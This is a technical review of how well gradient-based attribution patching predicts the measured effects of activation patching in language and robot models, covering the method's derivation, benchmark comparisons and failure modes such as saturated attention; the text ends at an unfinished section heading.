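# How accurately first-order linear attributions predict the effects of real interventions on neural networks

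## What does a linear attribution predict, and which intervention tests it?

A linear attribution estimates how much one internal part of a neural network contributes to one of its outputs. Researchers compute it from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when each internal number changes slightly. The estimate substitutes for an experiment in which someone changes the part, runs the network again and records what happens to the output. The experiment measures that part's effect directly, but each part needs its own run, and a large model can have billions of parts. The gradient gives estimates for all of them at once.

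Most of the work on these estimates comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, and most of it concerns language models. Researchers use the estimates to find the few parts of a network that produce a behaviour, such as recalling which city a landmark is in. An estimate is accurate if it matches the experiment's result, but there are several versions of the experiment, and they give different results.

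### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's own vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back in. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total to give the probabilities.

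Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several parallel heads whose outputs are summed. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. At each position, it takes the dot product of the query there with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, applies a softmax to turn these scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the corresponding values. The queries and keys therefore determine how much of each position's value the head moves.

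Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons.

Single neurons rarely have one clear meaning, because a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active on any input. These directions are called features, and people can often tell what they represent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge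 and on mentions of it in several languages. When Anthropic's researchers fixed this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes heads and neurons, which belong to the architecture, from features, which are closer to hypotheses about which variables the model uses. The distinction matters less for measuring effects, so "component" will mean any internal part whose activation (the number or vector it produces on a given input) a researcher can change.

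### Changing a component and measuring the result

The standard experiment is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on a contrasting prompt, "The Louvre is in", and stores the activations from this source run. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", the base run, but replaces the activation of one component, such as the output of an MLP layer, with the stored one. The rest of the model computes onward from there. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the component carried information about the landmark.

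The contrasting prompt determines which components the experiment can detect. Both prompts here are English statements about a location, so components that represent only those facts have the same activation in both runs, and patching them has no effect. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would point to the components that represent the prompt's language.

Measuring the effect of a patch requires a metric, a single quantity computed from the output, such as the log-probability of "Rome" or the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The measured effect is the metric after the patch minus the metric in the unpatched base run. Ablation is a patch whose replacement value is uninformative, such as zero or the component's average over many prompts.

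### Replacing the rerun with a slope

Fix the base prompt and regard everything downstream of the component as one function M, which takes the component's activation and returns the metric. Write a for the activation in the base run, a′ for the activation in the source run, and δ = a′ − a for the patch difference. The measured effect is then M(a′) − M(a), and a Taylor expansion around a gives

M(a′) − M(a) = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + …

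where ∇M(a) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation in the base run, H is the matrix of second derivatives at the same point, and the dots stand for higher-order terms. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

To predict the effect of changing an activation, a linear attribution multiplies each entry's change by that entry's slope and adds up the products. A residual stream vector in OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so the prediction is the sum of 768 products.

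Nanda introduced the method under this name in *Attribution Patching* and gave a reason to expect it to work. A well-chosen pair of prompts differs in one detail, so patching one component should be a small change, and a curve is nearly straight over a small change. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that engineers had already used the same first-order expansion to choose which parts of a network to prune.

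Attribution patching is faster than activation patching because backpropagation computes the gradients for every activation in a single backward pass. One forward pass on the source prompt gives every a′, and one on the base prompt gives every a. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. Nanda compares the two methods on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. On a 100-token prompt, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, since a backward pass uses roughly as much compute as two forward passes, which makes it about 30,000 times faster. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, too many to patch one by one.

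Researchers therefore use the estimates as a filter. They rank all components by the size of the estimate, then patch the ones at the top of the list. Patching reveals which of these have a large estimate but no real effect. A false negative, a component with a small estimate but a large real effect, ranks far down the list, so researchers may never patch it.

A linear attribution can underestimate or overestimate the effect of a patch when the metric is curved. Suppose the metric is M(a) = 2a − 0.5a², with a = 1 in the base run and a = 0 in the source run. Patching the source activation into the base run changes M from 1.5 to 0, a measured effect of −1.5. The attribution multiplies the slope in the base run, 2 − a = 1, by the change in a, −1, which gives an estimate of −1. It misses a third of the effect because the slope rises from 1 to 2 as a falls to 0. If the runs are swapped, the slope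 in the base run is 2 and the change in a is +1, so the estimate is +2, while the measured effect is +1.5. Both estimates would be exact if M were a straight line.

### One component at a time

Each estimate is for changing one component alone, so adding up exact estimates can still give the wrong effect for changing several components together. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, M = ab, and both are 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run. Patching either activation alone changes M by −1, and the gradient estimate is exactly −1. Patching both together also changes M by −1, from 1 to 0, but the two estimates add up to −2, twice the actual change.

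The formula is linear in δ, so the estimate for an attention layer equals the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head equals the sum of its estimates over token positions. Nanda warns that estimates can't be summed this way across layers. A head in layer 8 takes part of its input from the heads in layer 7, so the estimate for a layer 7 head already includes the part of its effect that passes through layer 8. Adding the two estimates would count that part twice.

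Even the measured effects of single components need not add up to their joint effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched windows of three, five and ten adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, using prompts about facts, and compared the results with the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. The peak joint effect was between 1.4 and 1.75 times the peak of the sums. Accurate estimates for single components therefore do not reliably predict the effect of removing a whole group.

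### Direct and total effects

A component can influence the output by two routes. What it adds to the residual stream contributes directly to the final logits, and it also changes the inputs, and therefore the outputs, of later layers. The direct effect is the change in the metric through the first route alone, with every later component held at its base value. The indirect effect is the rest of the total effect. Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect because later components recompute after the patch. Attribution patching estimates the total effect too, because backpropagation sums the slopes over all routes.

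The direct and total effects can differ greatly. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, whose contribution rises when a researcher ablates another head that does the same job. In one study they cite, this compensation restored about 0.7 of what the ablation removed. A head that directly adds X to the correct logit would then have a total effect of only about 0.3X. More often, the total effect is larger than the direct effect. The model computes its next-token prediction at the last position, so a component at any earlier position has no direct effect on that prediction, though the answer may depend on it.

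Kramár and colleagues chose the total effect as their standard. They note that the direct effect is easy to compute for all components, so it needs no fast approximation, but it misses components that affect the output only through other components. If a backup-protected head has a direct effect of X and an attribution near 0.3X, the gap is not an error in the attribution, which estimates the total effect.

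Path patching gives a finer measurement by letting a change in one component reach only one chosen later component. This shows whether component A affects C directly or only through B. The connection between two components is called an edge, and the first-order estimate of its effect is the change that the upstream component makes to the residual stream, multiplied by the gradient at the downstream component's input.

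### Which run is the base

Researchers usually call the prompt that shows the behaviour "clean" and the contrasting prompt "corrupted". Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests which components are necessary to keep the behaviour, and patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these experiments differ, and use logic gates to explain why.

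The product M = ab behaves like an AND gate. In the clean run both inputs are 1, and patching either one to 0 makes the output 0. In the corrupted run both are 0, and patching either one to 1 leaves the output at 0 because the other input is still 0. The OR gate M = a + b − ab shows the opposite pattern. Patching either input to 1 in the corrupted run restores the output, and patching either one to 0 in the clean run leaves it unchanged. Transformers contain both arrangements. One head may depend on an earlier one, as in an AND gate, and redundant heads resemble an OR gate.

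The gradient agrees with the experiment in all four cases. For the product, the slope with respect to a is b, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. For the OR gate, the slope is 1 − b, which is 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. So an attribution of zero can be correct for a component that the behaviour depends on, provided that the researcher took the gradient in the run where patching that component also does nothing. The literature has no settled convention for which run to use. Nanda's post takes the gradient in the corrupted run, while Kramár and colleagues take it in the clean run.

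### The replacement value and the metric

Even with the base run fixed, the measured effect depends on what replaces the activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared six replacements on indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They scored each attention head and MLP layer by how far ablating it moved the model's predictions from those of the intact model.

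Zero ablation replaces a component's value with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its mean. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another random prompt from the task. Counterfactual ablation uses its value on the same sentence with other random names, and counterfactual mean ablation uses its average over such sentences. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms the predictions least, found by gradient descent.

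| Replacement | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing it does about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. The two methods also rank the components differently (correlation 0.590). Li and Janson explain the gap by noting that a replacement deletes the information the activation carried and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training, in which case part of the damage comes from its unfamiliarity. They prove that the optimal constant gives the smallest effect of any replacement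 that ignores the input, and they argue that this effect is therefore the right measure of a component's importance.

That argument holds if the question is how well the model could do without the component. Patching between two prompts is usually meant to find which component carries the fact that distinguishes them, so it inserts that information deliberately. Li and Janson also set gradients aside as "inherently local". This is a fair objection to treating a gradient as a measure of general importance, but attribution patching predicts only the effect of one specified replacement. The gradient is the same for every row of the table, and only the patch difference changes. An attribution computed with a counterfactual patch difference therefore does not predict the effect of zero ablation.

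The method of corrupting the prompt also matters. Zhang and Nanda compared two common methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL: adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They patched clean activations into the corrupted run, so the corruption determined the base run. The peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that didn't occur in training. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from three heads in GPT-2 small that copy names. On uncorrupted sentences, those heads place an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name. With noise, the weight splits almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21, whereas swapping the names preserves the pattern with the roles reversed.

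The choice of metric also affects the result. On the same factual prompts with the swapped subject, Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects at the subject's last token and divided by the effects at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the difference between two logits. Someone who measured only probability would conclude that the model handles the fact mostly at the subject's last token, but the logit difference gives little sign of this.

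Probability is a troublesome metric because it responds unevenly to changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Probability also cannot fall below zero, which limits how much harm it can register. In Zhang and Nanda's test on indirect object identification, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Probability therefore missed a head known to harm performance, which the logit difference detected. Both papers favor the logit difference for this kind of search.

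The choice of metric also affects how accurate a linear estimate can be. The logit difference is linear in the final logits, so, as Kramár and colleagues observe, it might favour attribution patching more than the log-probability they used. Other metrics, such as Li and Janson's, measure the distance from the base run's own predictions. Such a metric is at its minimum in the base run, where the distance is zero, so its slope there is also zero. The first-order estimate is then exactly zero for every component, however large the measured effects are.

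## How closely do the estimates match measured effects on heads, neurons and edges?

Researchers can check attribution patching directly by patching a component, comparing the measured effect with the estimate, and repeating this for as many components as compute allows. How closely the estimates appear to match the measured effects depends on how researchers summarise these pairs.

### Four kinds of agreement

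Estimates can be compared with measured effects by size, sign, rank or recall. They agree in size when the two numbers are close, in sign when the estimate correctly predicts whether the patch raises or lowers the metric, and in rank when both put the components in the same order. Recall is the share of the components with the largest measured effects that also have the largest estimates.

To judge how well the estimates match the size of the measured effects, researchers often report a relative error, such as the total error divided by the total size of the measured effects. They also fit a line to the plotted pairs of estimated and measured effects and report R², the share of the variation in the measured effects that the line explains. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a rising straight line, whatever its slope. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation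 of the ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of component pairs that the estimates and the measured effects put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

Estimates can do well on one measure of accuracy and badly on another. If every estimate is exactly half the measured effect, the sizes are all wrong by 50%, but the signs, ranks and recall are perfect and the Pearson correlation is 1. If every estimate has the right size but the wrong sign, a list sorted by absolute size is still in the right order. Recall can be poor even when the rank correlation is high. If the estimates put the most important of 1,000 components last and the other 999 in exactly the right order, the Spearman correlation is 0.994, but someone patching components in that order would patch the other 999 before reaching the most important one.

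The kind of accuracy that matters depends on how researchers use the estimates. Those who use them only to decide what to patch need high recall, because they will measure the size and sign of each effect when they patch. Nanda takes this view and considers false negatives far worse than false positives or errors in size. Researchers who report the estimates as findings without patching also need the size and sign to be right.

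### Heads and layers in GPT-2 small

Nanda's post compared estimated and measured effects on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The metric was the difference between the logits of two names, and the patches went from the clean run into the corrupted run. Scatter plots showed good agreement for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention weights. Splitting each head by token position gave much the same result. Agreement was also good for the outputs of whole attention layers and most MLP layers, but bad for the full residual stream and the first MLP layer.

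Nanda explains this by the relative size of the change. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before each layer reads it, so a change matters in proportion to the rest of the vector. One head's output is a small part of the stream, but a patch to the whole stream replaces everything, and the first MLP layer writes to the stream when it holds little else. Nanda also suspects that this layer works as a second lookup table for tokens in GPT-2 small. The model has about 50,000 possible tokens and nothing meaningful between them, so the slope at one token gives little information about another.

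Even the poor estimates for the residual stream showed roughly where the important information was. Nanda also compared the two methods by rank and found an oddity in the backup heads. Their responses to a full patch largely cancel out, so the measured effect is small, but they don't cancel partway through the change, so the gradient can be large. These are false positives by the usual standard, but Nanda sees some benefit in them because they draw attention to heads that do take part in the task. These results come from one task in one small model, and Nanda recommended the method for generating hypotheses that a researcher then tests in other ways.

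### Edges: a weak fit and a good circuit

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) measured the agreement for edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Their method, edge attribution patching, is meant to recover circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out particular tasks. It estimates the effect of corrupting each edge, averages the absolute estimates over pairs of prompts, and keeps the edges with the highest scores. They tested it on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out: indirect object identification, a number-comparison task called Greater-Than, and completing Python docstrings, which describe what a function does.

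The docstring model was small enough for them to patch the edges one by one. They plotted the measured effects against the estimates and found an R² of only 0.27. The fitted line was

measured effect = 0.531 × estimate − 0.049

and they concluded from the slope that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

The slope is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it is low mainly as a result of scatter in the points. A least-squares slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the measured effects divided by the spread of the estimates. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the two spreads are almost equal. Predicting the estimates from the measured effects instead would have given a slope of about 0.51, and the same reasoning would have made the measured effects look twice too large.

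The evidence of overestimation is better for a few edges far from the line. For one of them, an edge into a second-layer head, Syed and colleagues moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value in small steps. The metric rose steeply at first and then flattened, so the initial slope predicted a larger rise than the full change produced. The other outliers they examined behaved the same way.

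Edge attribution patching still recovered known circuits well. The cutoff for including edges was lowered step by step, and at each step two shares were recorded: the share of the known circuit's edges that were included and the share of all other edges that were wrongly included. Edge attribution patching did best on indirect object identification and Greater-Than, beating ACDC, an earlier method that tests edges with activation patching and removes those that make little difference. On docstrings, one version of ACDC did better.

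Attribution scores can recover a circuit well even when they estimate effects poorly, because recovery only requires the circuit's edges to score higher than the rest. In the published version of their paper, Syed and colleagues reported that in the indirect object task, the scores of edges in the circuit had a standard deviation of 0.140, against 0.008 for edges outside it. Only six edges outside the circuit scored above 0.25 in absolute value. With a gap that wide, even a twofold error moves few edges from one group to the other.

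However, the weak fit and the best recovery come from different tasks. Syed and colleagues measured the fit on docstrings, where ACDC did better than their method. They did not measure it on the two tasks where their method did better, because patching every edge of GPT-2 small would have taken too much compute. The estimates on those tasks may have fit better than the R² of 0.27 on docstrings. They also acknowledge that the known circuits are an imperfect standard, since people found them by hand.

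Combining the two methods gave better results on the docstring task. Edge attribution patching first removed most edges using little compute, and ACDC then tested the rest.

### The cost of finding the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues evaluated recall much more thoroughly, on open Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested single MLP neurons and the query, key, value and output of each attention head, each at every token position. For neurons they used the activation after the nonlinearity. Patching before or after the nonlinearity has the same effect, but the metric is closer to linear in the activation after it, which improves the estimate.

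Their measure is the cost of verified recall. A researcher patches components in order of their estimates, largest first, until they have found the K components with the largest measured effects. The measure counts the forward passes this takes, plus the compute used for the estimates. With a perfect ordering, the patching would take K passes. If the component with the second-largest effect is 5,000th on the list, finding the top two takes 5,000 passes, even if the first pass finds the top one. A single bad false negative can therefore account for most of the total, while a moderate error in the size of an estimate may add nothing.

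The comparison across models used the ratio of each method's compute to that of the perfect ordering, averaged over all values of K. Each K had weight 1/K, so the range from 1 to 10 counted about as much as the range from 10 to 100. Attribution patching outperformed all the competing methods, none of which used gradients. One of them patched components in no particular order, and others patched groups of components together to narrow down where the large effects were.

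The first tests used single pairs of closely matched prompts. For neurons, the prompts named a city, Barcelona or Beijing, and asked for its country. For attention, they were two sentences about people giving each other drinks, with different names. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the plain method produced many false negatives on the city prompts, especially among queries and keys. Recomputing the attention weights exactly removed most of them. A test with a looser target, finding 90% of the K largest effects, showed that the false negatives remaining even in the improved version were a small minority of the important components.

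Kramár and colleagues also tested attribution patching on two unrelated passages from a large text collection, because closely matched prompts differ in only a few details and might make the method look more accurate than it usually is. It was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, which they call tentative evidence that it doesn't depend on a careful choice of prompts. A plausible reason is that a single head or neuron makes up a small part of the residual stream even when the prompts have nothing in common. They were less confident in attribution patching for whole layers, for which they suggest ordinary activation patching.

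The method also did well over sets of 120 prompt pairs for indirect object identification and 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an". Averaging over prompts helped with errors that arise when a component's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because these errors tend to occur on particular prompts.

These averages give little information about size or sign. Kramár and colleagues averaged the measured effects over the prompts before taking the absolute value, but they took absolute values of the estimates before averaging, so that errors on different prompts could not cancel a real effect. A component that raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest can therefore have a large estimate but an average effect near zero. In a search, this overestimate only adds a few unnecessary forward passes.

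They say they did not test how closely the sizes of the estimates match the measured effects, or how common false positives are. Their results support using attribution patching to decide what to patch, but are not evidence that an individual estimate is close to the true value.

On the indirect object task, their improved method did notably worse when they patched clean activations into the corrupted run, the direction Nanda had used. They had no satisfactory explanation for this, and changing the metric seemed to make little difference.

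### Bounding what the search missed

A researcher who has patched the top thousand components still doesn't know whether a large effect lies further down the list. Kramár and colleagues propose a test that doesn't use gradients. It patches a random subset of components all at once, records the effect, and repeats this many times with new subsets. In their experiments, each component had a 1% or 3% chance of being in any subset. For a component n, the estimate is

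(average effect of subsets that contain n) − (average effect of subsets that do not)

If effects are additive, the other components contribute equally to both averages and cancel, leaving the effect of n. Each run also gives information about every component, so the researcher doesn't need a separate run for each one.

Kramár and colleagues then run a hypothesis test on every component that they haven't patched individually. The null hypothesis is that the component's effect is at least as large as some threshold, rather than the usual one that there is no effect. Rejecting it means that the effect is probably smaller than the threshold. They use the weakest result across these components, and the smallest threshold at which they can still reject the hypothesis is an upper bound on any effect they missed.

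The test covered the components outside the top 1,024 and put an upper bound on the size of any effect missed among them. On a single prompt pair with one large false negative, the bound fell to the size of that effect fairly early in the sampling. On a set of prompts with no large false negative, the bound kept falling with more samples, and the whole test took much less compute than patching 1,024 components on every prompt pair.

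The test's weakness is its assumption that effects add up, which fails for adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, as patching windows of layers showed. Kramár and colleagues calculated the resulting bias for a simple model in which components interact in pairs. The bias for a given component is the probability of inclusion in a subset multiplied by the sum of that component's interactions with all the others. Small subsets therefore reduce the bias, but the test could still give a misleading result for a component with many interactions in the same direction. The test also assumes that the subset effects are roughly normally distributed, which seemed true when they inspected the effects.

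### Size and rank in newer models

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues that lists the accuracy of the estimates among the field's unsolved problems. Several papers in 2026 measured it directly.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ranked attention heads by estimated effect and by measured effect. Kendall's τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B. Ignoring ties, this means that the rankings put between 68% and 86% of pairs of heads in the same order. Even in that Gemma test, the estimated sizes were poor, with an average error on the five most important heads equal to 52% of the range of measured effects.

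The estimates also ranked the top heads unreliably. On a number-comparison task in GPT-2, an average of only 70.1% of the five heads with the largest estimates were also among the five with the largest measured effects. On indirect object identification, the estimates picked out 95% of the heads in a circuit of 20. As an example of a missed head, Zhang and Wang give head 11 in layer 4, which ranks 7th by measured effect but 27th by estimate. Its estimate was too small by a factor of 4.4, so anyone who patched only the 20 heads with the largest estimates would have missed it.

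The errors look much smaller for neurons. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B and compared the measured effects with the estimates. On three tasks, the total error was between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total measured effect. After the paper replaced some of the estimates, mostly the largest, with exact measurements, the resulting lists contained nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

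For attention heads in the same model, Zhang and Wang report an error of 61% on factual prompts. This is thirty or forty times the neuron error, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The neuron error is averaged over thousands of neurons, divided by their total effect and measured on the logit difference. The head error covers only the five most important heads, is divided by the range of effects and is measured on log-probability.

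A few estimates can also be far off even when the total error is low. In a small test on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. Lower total error doesn't guarantee better recall. In one test on attention heads in Qwen3-8B, a different rule for choosing which heads to patch reduced the error by 11%, but recall of the ten largest effects fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

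The errors often lean in one direction. In roughly half of the Gemma tests, at least three quarters of the neurons had errors with the same sign. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the effects of attention heads over 100 sets of prompts in two Qwen models. The net error that remained across heads was 81% to 96% of what it would have been if every head had erred in the same direction, whereas random errors would have largely cancelled. Using more prompts does not remove errors of this type.

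Averaging can also hide errors on individual prompts, even when every estimate is wrong. In the earlier example with a curved metric, the estimated size of the effect was 1 in one direction and 2 in the other, while the true size was 1.5 both times. Each estimate is wrong by a third, but their average is exactly right. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives a general result for mirrored sets, which contain every pair of prompts in both directions. On a mirrored set, the average error of ordinary attribution patching is approximately twice as large as that of an estimate whose gradient is taken at the midpoint between the two activations, and has the opposite sign. Constant curvature causes no error in the midpoint estimate, so it causes none in the average of the ordinary estimates either.

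### Two robot models, two results

Vision-language-action models control robots by using camera images and a written instruction to produce the robot's next movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested attribution patching on two such models, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both had extra training on the robot tasks used in the test.

They corrupted the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general terms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming an object that wasn't in the scene, and deleting the instruction. For each layer of the part of the model that generates movements, they then estimated the effect of patching the self-attention output on the squared distance between the model's prediction and a target from a recorded demonstration. They also carried out the patches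 for a subset of layers.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The estimates track the measured effects closely in GR00T N1.7 but are almost uncorrelated with them in π0.5, where neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. The π0.5 estimates are too small in most layers, especially the early ones.

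The estimates sometimes had the wrong sign as well. For prompts with reversed directions, the estimates for four layers of π0.5 were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative and tens of times larger in magnitude. Across the patched layers, reversed directions had the largest positive estimated effect of the five corruptions, but their measured effect was negative. Excluding these prompts raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251, which is still weak.

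Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the many layers between an early patch and the output, and that reversed directions may push some layers past a threshold. They did not test either explanation. They also maintain that the broad pattern still holds, with early layers reacting most to changes in the instruction.

The patched component was a whole attention output, which is coarser than a single head or neuron. Coarseness alone can't explain the failure, because the GR00T N1.7 experiments patched the same type of component with the same kinds of corruption. The two models differ in how the instruction reaches the part that generates movements, among other things, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible.

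## Why does the gradient mislead when attention is saturated?

Many of the false negatives that Kramár and colleagues found in Pythia-12B were attention queries and keys. A query or key affects the output only through its head's attention weights, and the softmax that computes those weights is nearly flat over much of its range. Where it is flat, its gradient is close to zero, and so is the estimate, even if the patch would move nearly all of the head's attention to another token.

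### The weight on one token is a sigmoid

At any given position, patching one key changes only one of the head's attention scores, the score s of that key's token. The other scores stay the same, so the sum of their exponentials is a constant, S. The weight on the token is

w = exp(s) / (exp(s) + S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), with g = s − ln S

The attention weight w is a sigmoid function of g, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the head can attend to only two tokens, g is the difference between their scores. If it can attend to more than two, ln S acts as a combined score for all the other tokens. The slope is w(1 − w), which peaks at 0.25 when w is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as w approaches 0 or 1.

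Suppose the gap is 6 in the base run, so the attention weight is 0.9975 and its slope is 0.0025. A patch that lowers the gap by 8, to −2, cuts the weight to 0.12, a fall of 0.88. The gradient predicts a fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, which is more than 40 times too small.

If we swap the runs, the gap starts at −2 and the patch raises it to 6. The slope at −2 is 0.105, so the gradient predicts a rise of 0.84. The measured rise is 0.88. The two activations and the size of the change in weight are the same as before, but the error falls from 98% to about 4% because we now take the gradient on a steeper part of the curve.

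| Gap in base run | Gap after patch | Measured change in weight | Change predicted by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| −2 | 6 | +0.88 | +0.84 |
| 6 | −6 | −0.995 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 8 | +0.50 | +2.00 |

The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on which run is the base. Attention often saturates in the run where the behaviour occurs, because a head may attend almost entirely to the one relevant token. Taking the gradient in the other run can give a better estimate, but of the effect of a different experiment, which tests sufficiency instead of necessity. That gradient also misleads if attention is saturated in both runs, as in the third row of the table.

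The last row shows the opposite error, an overestimate. The slope is steepest when the gap is 0, and the gradient predicts that the weight will rise by 2, although no weight can exceed 1.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues fix the problem by computing the change in attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. For a query, they first run the model on the source prompt and store the queries. They then run it on the base prompt and store the keys and attention weights. Combining each source query with the base keys gives the attention weights that would result from patching that query. The estimate is the change in those weights multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to them:

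estimate = Σₖ (w′ₖ − wₖ) · ∂M/∂wₖ

Here k runs over the tokens that the head can attend to, w is a weight in the base run, and w′ is the weight after the patch. A head's output is linear in the weights, so the formula gives the same result as computing the head's new output exactly and then applying attribution patching to that output. Any remaining error comes from the layers after the head.

Keys take more work because each key affects the attention weights at its own position and at every later one, so its estimate sums the same formula over all those positions. The naive method recomputes the full grid of attention weights for each key, so its compute grows with the cube of the prompt length.

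When one score changes, the sigmoid gives the new weight w′ on that token, and the weights on the other tokens are all multiplied by (1 − w′) / (1 − w), where w is the old weight, so the full softmax doesn't have to be recomputed. The method needs only one new score for each pair of query and key, so the compute grows with the square of the prompt length. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

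On the city prompts, where this fix most reduced the false negatives, Kramár and colleagues also measured how much patching each query or key changed any attention weight. Many of the components the plain method missed were queries and keys whose patching changed a weight by a large amount, as saturation would produce.

The fix covers only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly. The effect of patching a neuron or an earlier head's output may pass through the softmaxes of several later heads, and the estimate still relies on their slopes in the base run. The fix computes the change in the patched head's own attention weights exactly in both patching directions, so that head's softmax can't explain why Kramár and colleagues' improved method did worse when they patched clean activations into the corrupted run.

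### When another token takes over the weight

The gradient can also be near zero because two tokens carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. In its example, a head attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens' values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Ablating the first token's score makes the softmax move its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Only ablating both scores changes the output.

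The slope of the metric with respect to one score shows why the gradient vanishes. Write mₖ for the slope of the metric with respect to the weight on token k. Raising the score of token j raises its own weight and lowers all the others, since the weights must sum to one. The result is

∂M/∂sⱼ = wⱼ · Σₖ wₖ (mⱼ − mₖ), summed over every other token k

This slope can be small for two reasons. In saturated attention, the weights on the other tokens are close to zero. In attention self-repair, the other weights may be large, but the slopes mⱼ and mₖ are nearly equal, so their difference is close to zero.

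Patching a saturated key can have a large effect that the gradient misses. But when two tokens are redundant, patching one token's attention score has almost no effect, so the gradient's near-zero estimate is correct. The estimate is wrong only for patches that change both scores, much as it is for an OR gate whose inputs are both 1.

To see how common this is, Edin and colleagues selected the most influential attention weights and looked for cases where at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Because they chose the cases for their similar slopes, the result shows that attention self-repair occurs often, but not what share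 of a model's attention it affects.

### How GIM changes the backward pass

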